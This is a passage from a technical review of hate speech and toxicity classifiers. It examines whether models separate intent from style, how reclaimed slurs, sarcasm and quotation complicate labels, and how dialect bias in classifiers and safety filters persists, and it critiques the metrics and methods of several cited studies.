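Explicit and implicit posts differ in topic and target as well as style. To change only the style, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite 1,000 explicitly hateful tweets with sarcasm, stereotypes or coded language, keeping the target and the degree of prejudice. Human reviewers checked the rewrites and kept 375. The researchers then used these to test detectors trained only on explicit posts. CADET scored 0.76, HATE-WATCH 0.68, PEACE 0.63, HateBERT 0.56 and HateXplain 0.55.

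This is the most direct test of style in the paper, but as described, all 375 tweets are hateful. The researchers also made harmless rewrites to check that the detectors were not just reacting to rewritten text, but excluded them from the scores. Without harmless posts, false alarms are impossible, so a detector that flagged everything would get a perfect F1 for the hateful class.

The paper again calls the scores macro F1, which makes little sense for a test with one class. If they are F1 for the hateful class, precision is 1 and recall is F1/(2 − F1). CADET would then have caught about 61% of the rewrites, or 230 tweets, and HATE-WATCH about 52%, or 193. That is a useful improvement unless CADET got it by flagging more posts of every kind. Results on the harmless rewrites could have shown whether it did.

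Zhao and colleagues report "minimal degradation" from the change in style, but they do not give scores for the original versions of the same tweets or say whether those originals were in the training data. If they were, the test would measure how well a detector recognises new versions of tweets it was trained on. GPT-4 failed on 625 of the 1,000 tweets, and the rest are probably those whose prejudice is easiest to express indirectly, which may also affect the result.

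### Why a factor need not match its name

Even a model that performs well may not have separated intent from style. Suppose a text depends on two independent factors, intent a and style b, which both follow a standard normal distribution. Now define

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

The factors u and v are also independent and follow the same distribution as a and b, and a decoder can recover a and b from them exactly. A model that uses u and v will therefore reconstruct every text and satisfy the KL loss as well as one that uses a and b, yet both of its factors mix intent with style. More texts of the same kind will not help to choose between the two models. The HATE-WATCH paper cites earlier work on this problem as its reason for giving the factors some guidance, and the low score of its unguided version is consistent with that work.

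Labels rule out only some of these mixtures. The motivation factor must contain enough information to predict the hate label, but it can contain other information too. If most hateful training posts contain slurs and few harmless ones do, the model can store "contains a slur" in the motivation factor and still predict the hate label well. It can store the same fact in the style factor and still predict the style label. CADET has plenty of room for this duplication because its motivation factor has 768 numbers, as many as the standard version of RoBERTa uses to summarise the entire post.

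As evidence of separation, Zhao and colleagues present t-SNE plots, which show high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Hateful and harmless posts form distinct groups when plotted by the motivation factor but overlap when plotted by the other three. The model was trained to predict the hate label from the motivation factor, so these groups would appear whether the factor contained intent or a list of slurs. In the plots for CATCH and HATE-WATCH, posts from different platforms overlap, which shows at most that the distributions are similar across platforms. Counterfactual invariance for individual posts is a stronger condition.

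One of CADET's published examples suggests that the target factor does not always work as intended. For a post that calls immigrants insects, the model correctly predicts immigration status as the target, but with a probability of 0.0149, which gives no reason to trust the prediction. If the probabilities of all the targets add up to 1, this one can be the highest only if there are at least 68 targets.

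A better check would be to train a simple classifier to predict style from the motivation factor. If it succeeded, the factor would still contain information about style. The 375 rewrites would allow an even more direct test because each has the same intended meaning as its original. In a well-separated model, the style factor should change between the two versions, while the motivation factor should change much less than it does between unrelated posts. The paper reports neither result, so the case for CADET depends mainly on its detection scores. All the scores for the four systems here come from papers that share two authors, Paras Sheth and Huan Liu.

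Training can also reduce a model's reliance on style without naming each factor. *Learn from Failure* (2025) starts with an ordinary classifier and uses its mistakes to find posts that lack the usual spurious cues. It then trains a model to represent these posts similarly to others with the same label. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on implicit hate from new sources. It does not claim to have isolated the writer's intent, so the method can be judged by its errors alone.

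## When style is evidence of harm

CADET and most of the other methods described so far assume that style should not affect the label. The reasoning has four steps:

1. The label should depend only on a text's content.
2. People can express the same content in different styles.
3. Versions of a text that differ only in style therefore deserve the same label.
4. A classifier that labels them differently is wrong about at least one of them, so developers should train it to ignore style.

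The first step is true by definition, because content is whatever is supposed to decide the label. The second is doubtful. A message containing only a racial slur is hateful, while one containing only the neutral name of the same group is not. No neutral word has the same content as the slur, although a developer might describe the difference as one of tone. The fourth step also has a drawback, because a classifier that ignores style can lose useful evidence, as the coded phrase example showed.

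### Six hard cases

| Text | Change of style | Does the correct label change? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slur used as an insult | Use a neutral term | Yes, if the slur is what makes the text hateful | The platform, ideally with advice from the group |
| Reclaimed slur | Use a neutral term | No, if the author belongs to the group | Members of the group, who often disagree |
| Sarcastic insult | Say it bluntly | No, if the rewriter understood it | Readers who know the context |
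| Threat phrased as a joke | Remove the joke | Sometimes | The recipient, and moderators who know the relationship |
| Slur quoted in a complaint | Remove the quotation | Yes | The platform, through its rule on repeating slurs |
| Swearing among friends | Remove the swearing | No for hate speech, yes under a ban on bad language | The friends for hostility, the platform for language |

The second row depends on who is speaking, which the text may not reveal. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had members of the affected groups annotate 300 posts containing slurs against Black people, LGBTQ people or women. The annotators said whether they would report each post if its author belonged to the group, and if not. For the slur against Black people, the average gap between Perspective's score and the share of annotators who would report the post was 0.14 if the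 author was an outsider and 0.42 if the author was Black.

The annotators also disagreed with one another about whether and how a slur was reclaimed. Their agreement was between 0.05 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers recruited only a handful of people for each slur, through networks for AI researchers, so these figures do not describe whole communities. But they show that having group members label the data does not produce a single correct answer.

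*Policy Over Purpose* compares nine moderation systems and language models with the majority label on the same posts. Agreement beyond chance ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, partly because the majorities were weak. Explaining reclaimed language in the prompt helped some systems, but not always by improving their judgement. ShieldGemma's average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it became more lenient towards both. Estimating whether the author is LGBTQ may not help much either. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a classifier for Italian and Spanish that makes this estimate from a tweet and its author's profile. It did about as well as a strong BERT classifier without that information.

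The danger with sarcasm is that rewriting it can lose the insult. A good blunt version of "Great, another genius from over the border" is still an insult and keeps the label, but a rewriter who takes the words literally produces a compliment.

A threat such as "Post that again and I'll burn your house down lol" is harder to handle. The "lol" may show that the writer is not serious, or it may let a serious writer deny the threat later. Removing it could therefore turn a joke into a threat or leave a real threat unchanged. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) gives an example in which even identical texts need different labels. "Don't tell your mum about our chats" is alarming when an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old, but not when an older sibling sends it about a surprise present. No treatment of style can separate the two, because the classifier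 needs information about the sender.

Quotation changes what the writer is doing with a slur. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) reports that annotators were less likely to find a slur from an outsider harmful if the outsider was quoting it, discussing it or objecting to it. Many systems still react to the slur itself. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation services flag too much counter-speech, meaning posts that object to hate, and too many reclaimed slurs. In tests by Sabadin and colleagues, the smallest of three recent guard models flagged about 65% of counter-speech and 52% of reclaimed slurs. (All three authors have ties to a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour, and the guards were built to screen requests to chatbots, not social media posts.)

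Whether swearing among friends is evidence of harm can depend on how the label is defined. The HateCheck sentence "That's a great fucking idea" is not hateful under any definition of hate speech, but it breaks a rule against profanity.

### Dialect and the label

The case for making a classifier ignore style is strongest for dialect. People can be friendly or hostile in any dialect, and its grammar and spelling do not show whether a message is hostile. Speakers also do not usually choose a dialect to make a message more hostile, the way they might choose a slur.

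Toxicity classifiers have treated dialect as a sign of harm. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report that Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% for toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%. The second sentence is a harmless way of saying the same thing in African American English.

They then trained classifiers on two widely used collections of tweets. Of the tweets not marked "offensive" in the first collection, the classifier labelled 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English, the variety associated with white Americans. For the label "abusive" in the second collection, the rates were 26.0% and 4.5%. Of the tweets that annotators had marked as hateful, abusive or spam, the second classifier gave none of these labels to 30.5% of those in white-aligned English,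 compared with 4.2% of those in African American English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found systematic bias in classifiers trained on each of five collections.

These figures do not cleanly separate dialect from vocabulary. Sap and colleagues estimated dialect from the words in each tweet, using a program that associates some swear words and reclaimed slurs with African American English.

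A second experiment showed that the labels were part of the problem. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers about 1,351 tweets. Some workers saw only the tweet, some also saw its likely dialect, and others were asked to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the percentage who answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

| Question | Tweet only | Dialect shown | Race suggested |
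|---|---|---|---|
| Could this offend anyone? | 42.5 | 33.1 | 30.1 |
| Does it offend you? | 26.9 | 23.2 | 18.0 |

The text was the same in all three conditions, so information about the author changed the labels, although the effect of showing the dialect was not statistically significant for the second question. Some workers may have wanted to avoid appearing prejudiced. But if annotators who see only the text mistake dialect for offence, their labels contain the kind of measurement error described earlier, where swearing led annotators to mark harmless posts as toxic.

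### Why automated debiasing fell short

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested whether training methods could remove the bias without new labels. They used 86,000 tweets from the second collection.

LMixin trains two classifiers together. The first uses only the estimated dialect, so the second gains less from learning what dialect can already predict. After training, the developers discard the first. Other methods train on a selected third of the tweets. AFLite removes tweets that are easy for simple classifiers, while DataMaps can keep the ones that are hardest for the main model to learn.

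The researchers compared these methods with relabelling. They had the language model GPT-3 translate African American English tweets into white-aligned English. For instance, "Retweet if you fuck with this!!!!" became "Retweet if you like this!" If a tweet had the label "toxic" but a classifier judged its translation harmless, they changed the label to "non-toxic". This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, and the researchers agreed with 84% of the changes in a sample of 50.

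The table gives the false positive rate for African American English tweets and the share of tweets flagged in another collection, where users had reported their own race. All figures except the ratio are percentages.

| Training method | False positive rate | Flagged, white authors | Flagged, Black authors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.8 | 7.2 | 12.6 | 1.74 |
| LMixin | 16.1 | 7.5 | 12.6 | 1.67 |
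| Random third of the tweets | 16.7 | 8.3 | 13.2 | 1.60 |
| AFLite | 16.8 | 7.3 | 11.6 | 1.59 |
| Hardest third | 13.7 | 6.4 | 11.7 | 1.84 |
| Relabelling | 12.7 | 6.9 | 10.6 | 1.53 |

AFLite reduced the ratio between Black and white authors barely more than random selection did. Training on the hardest tweets lowered the false positive rate but increased the ratio. Relabelling did best on both measures, although a large gap remained. It also lowered F1 from 92.3% to 91.6%, but the test labels have the same bias as the training labels, so a better classifier could lose points for correct decisions.

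Zhou and colleagues contrast this problem with natural language inference, where most biases come from the way people wrote the examples and each example has a correct label. If the labels are wrong, training on only some of the tweets or changing the training loss does not correct them.

Relabelling assumes that a tweet and its translation deserve the same label. Zhou and colleagues say this does not hold when single words are swapped, such as the name of a minority group for that of a majority group. GPT-3's translations sometimes broke the assumption too, because they removed slurs and swear words along with the dialect. The researchers present the method as a demonstration and warn against using it in practice, partly because GPT-3's training data probably included few varieties of African American English.

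### Dialect bias in newer systems

Similar biases persist. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used classifier, scored text in African American English as 1.8 times as toxic on average. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reports that the best emotion classifiers it tested produced more false positives for anger and disgust, and fewer for joy, on text with more features of the dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which developers use to train chatbots, matched human preferences about 4% less often on African American English. Grammar can trigger bias even without rude vocabulary. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), six language models tended to continue text in the dialect in Standard American English, and grammar such as the double negative in "ain't nobody" had the strongest effect.

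The most direct test of safety filters is *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026), which uses prompts for image generators. GPT-5.4 translated 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful prompts into five dialects of English. The table shows the results, in per cent, for the open filter NSFW-T and OpenAI's moderation service.

| Dialect | Harmless prompts flagged by NSFW-T | Harmful prompts caught by OpenAI's service |
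|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6 | 30.0 |
| African American | 32.4 | 26.9 |
| Chicano | 43.8 | 28.2 |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3 | 28.5 |
| Indian | 15.7 | 29.8 |
| Jamaican | 8.0 | 25.4 |

The NSFW-T filter flagged many more harmless prompts in some dialects, while OpenAI's service missed slightly more harmful ones and rarely flagged harmless ones in any dialect. Unfamiliar spelling does not explain NSFW-T's errors, because its false positive rate moved by less than half a percentage point when random typos changed the prompts' embeddings as much as the dialects had.

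No native speakers checked the translations, which makes them a weaker part of the study. On one similarity measure, the harmless Chicano English prompts scored 0.61 with their originals, hardly more than the 0.56 between two different prompts in the same category. The largest effect in the table may therefore be partly due to changes in content. However, translating the prompts back into standard English showed little change in meaning.

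Kim and colleagues greatly reduced the bias by including dialect in the training data. A filter trained only on standard English had an average gap of 11.5 percentage points between its false positive rates on standard English and on the dialects. The gap fell to 5.2 points when 0.5% of the training prompts were in dialect, and to about 0.1 at 1%. The task was easy, with accuracy close to 100%, so moderators should not expect 1% to be enough elsewhere. The contrast with Zhou and colleagues' results makes sense because each translation in this study kept the label of its standard English original, so no annotator could mistake the dialect for harm.

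### Subtracting the misleading effect of a word

Swear words and slurs are harder to handle than dialect grammar because they are sometimes evidence of harm. *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called CCDF that tries to remove the misleading effect a word has regardless of context while keeping the useful effect it has in context.

The causal graph has four nodes: the sentence X, the words B in it that appear on a list of suspicious terms, a combination E of the two, and the prediction Y. X and B have arrows to E, and all three have arrows to Y. The path B → E → Y represents the useful effect of the listed words, and the direct arrow B → Y represents the misleading one. This graph describes how the model computes a prediction, whereas the graphs of Veitch and colleagues describe how people produce texts and labels.

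A separate small network scores each of X, B and E, and a formula fuses the three scores into Y(e, x, b). An asterisk marks an input that the model does not see, for which it uses a constant. The method calculates:

- total effect = Y(e, x, b) − Y(e\*, x\*, b\*)
- direct effect of the words = Y(e\*, x\*, b) − Y(e\*, x\*, b\*)
- debiased prediction = total effect − direct effect = Y(e, x, b) − Y(e\*, x\*, b)

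At test time, the model makes one prediction from the whole sentence and another from the listed words alone, then subtracts the second from the first, so nobody has to rewrite the sentence.

The fused score is log(Z/(1 + Z)), where Z is the product of the three networks' outputs. The published formula first applies tanh to each output, which can make Z negative and the logarithm undefined. The following example uses invented numbers and assumes outputs between 0 and 1 instead. Its input is a harmless sentence that contains a swear word, and the constant for an unseen input is 0.5.

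| | Toxic | Not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Listed words | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Sentence | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Combination | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Fused score, all inputs | −2.07 | −3.36 |
| Fused score, words only | −1.69 | −3.71 |
| Difference | −0.38 | 0.35 |

With all inputs, "toxic" has the higher score because the swear word outweighs the rest. After the subtraction, "not toxic" wins.

In this example, the score for the listed words almost cancels out, so the decision depends mainly on the other two networks. Those networks also receive the swear word as input and are trained on the same labels, so they can learn the same misleading association.

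Lu and colleagues tested the method on the tweets that Zhou and colleagues had used. They also ran an out-of-domain test on 6,000 artificial sentences, 600 of them toxic. The table gives percentages for RoBERTa-large.

| Measure | Ordinary | LMixin | CCDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.21 | 91.67 | 94.15 |
| F1 | 92.33 | 89.58 | 92.07 |
| False positives, neutral identity terms | 10.24 | 6.94 | 3.75 |
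| False positives, slurs and similar terms | 85.71 | 78.57 | 78.57 |
| False positives, swear words | 64.72 | 56.10 | 58.54 |
| Out-of-domain accuracy | 92.20 | 91.95 | 92.33 |
| Out-of-domain F1 | 82.20 | 85.35 | 86.40 |

CCDF kept nearly all of the accuracy that LMixin lost, and it reduced false positives most for neutral terms such as "gay". But F1 on tweets with those terms fell from 89.76% to 86.65%. Because there were fewer false positives, the lower F1 means that CCDF missed more of the toxic tweets that mention minorities. This barely affects the overall scores because only 602 of the 12,893 test tweets contain such terms.

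The result for slurs is very uncertain. The false positive rates are consistent with a group of just 14 harmless tweets, in which case false alarms fell from 12 to 11. For swear words, CCDF still flagged more than half of the harmless tweets.

The out-of-domain gain is also doubtful. Accuracy rose by 0.13 points, or about eight more sentences classified correctly, and a program that flagged nothing would be 90% accurate. The paper describes its F1 as weighted by class size, but an accuracy of 92.33% on this test set implies a weighted F1 of at least 90% and a macro F1 of at most 84%, and the reported 86.40% is consistent with neither. The method also doesn't specifically address dialect, which Lu and colleagues leave to future work.

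### Three options for a designer

A designer can require full invariance, so that no change of style affects the decision. This is reasonable for dialect grammar and spelling, but if it applied to every aspect of style, a classifier would have to treat a slur and a neutral term alike.

Partial invariance requires consistency only for changes that should not matter. Developers would train the classifier to give the same score to a post written in two dialects, but let the score change when a slur replaces a neutral term. Demir and colleagues similarly labelled each pair of prompts by whether the difference mattered. But someone has to sort the pairs, and even members of the targeted group may disagree about how to sort those with reclaimed slurs.

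The third option is to use two labels, one for hostility and one for severity of expression. "That's a great fucking idea" would be low on hostility and high on severity, and a polite argument for expelling a minority would be the reverse. Only the hostility score should be invariant to style. One classifier could then serve both a children's game, which would act on either score, and an adult forum, which would act only on hostility. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) takes a step in this direction by giving language models a rubric that covers severity, the target group and intent.

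Two labels would also make the annotators' task clearer. In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, workers gave quite different answers about whether a tweet offended them and whether it could offend anyone, and a single "offensive" label mixes those questions. But separate labels do not remove disagreement. Chance and colleagues asked whether each slur was derogatory separately from whether to report the post, and agreement on the first question was only 0.19 to 0.33. Annotators could also rate ordinary African American English as severe, which would move the dialect bias from one score to the other. The severity score therefore needs to respond to swearing but not to dialect.
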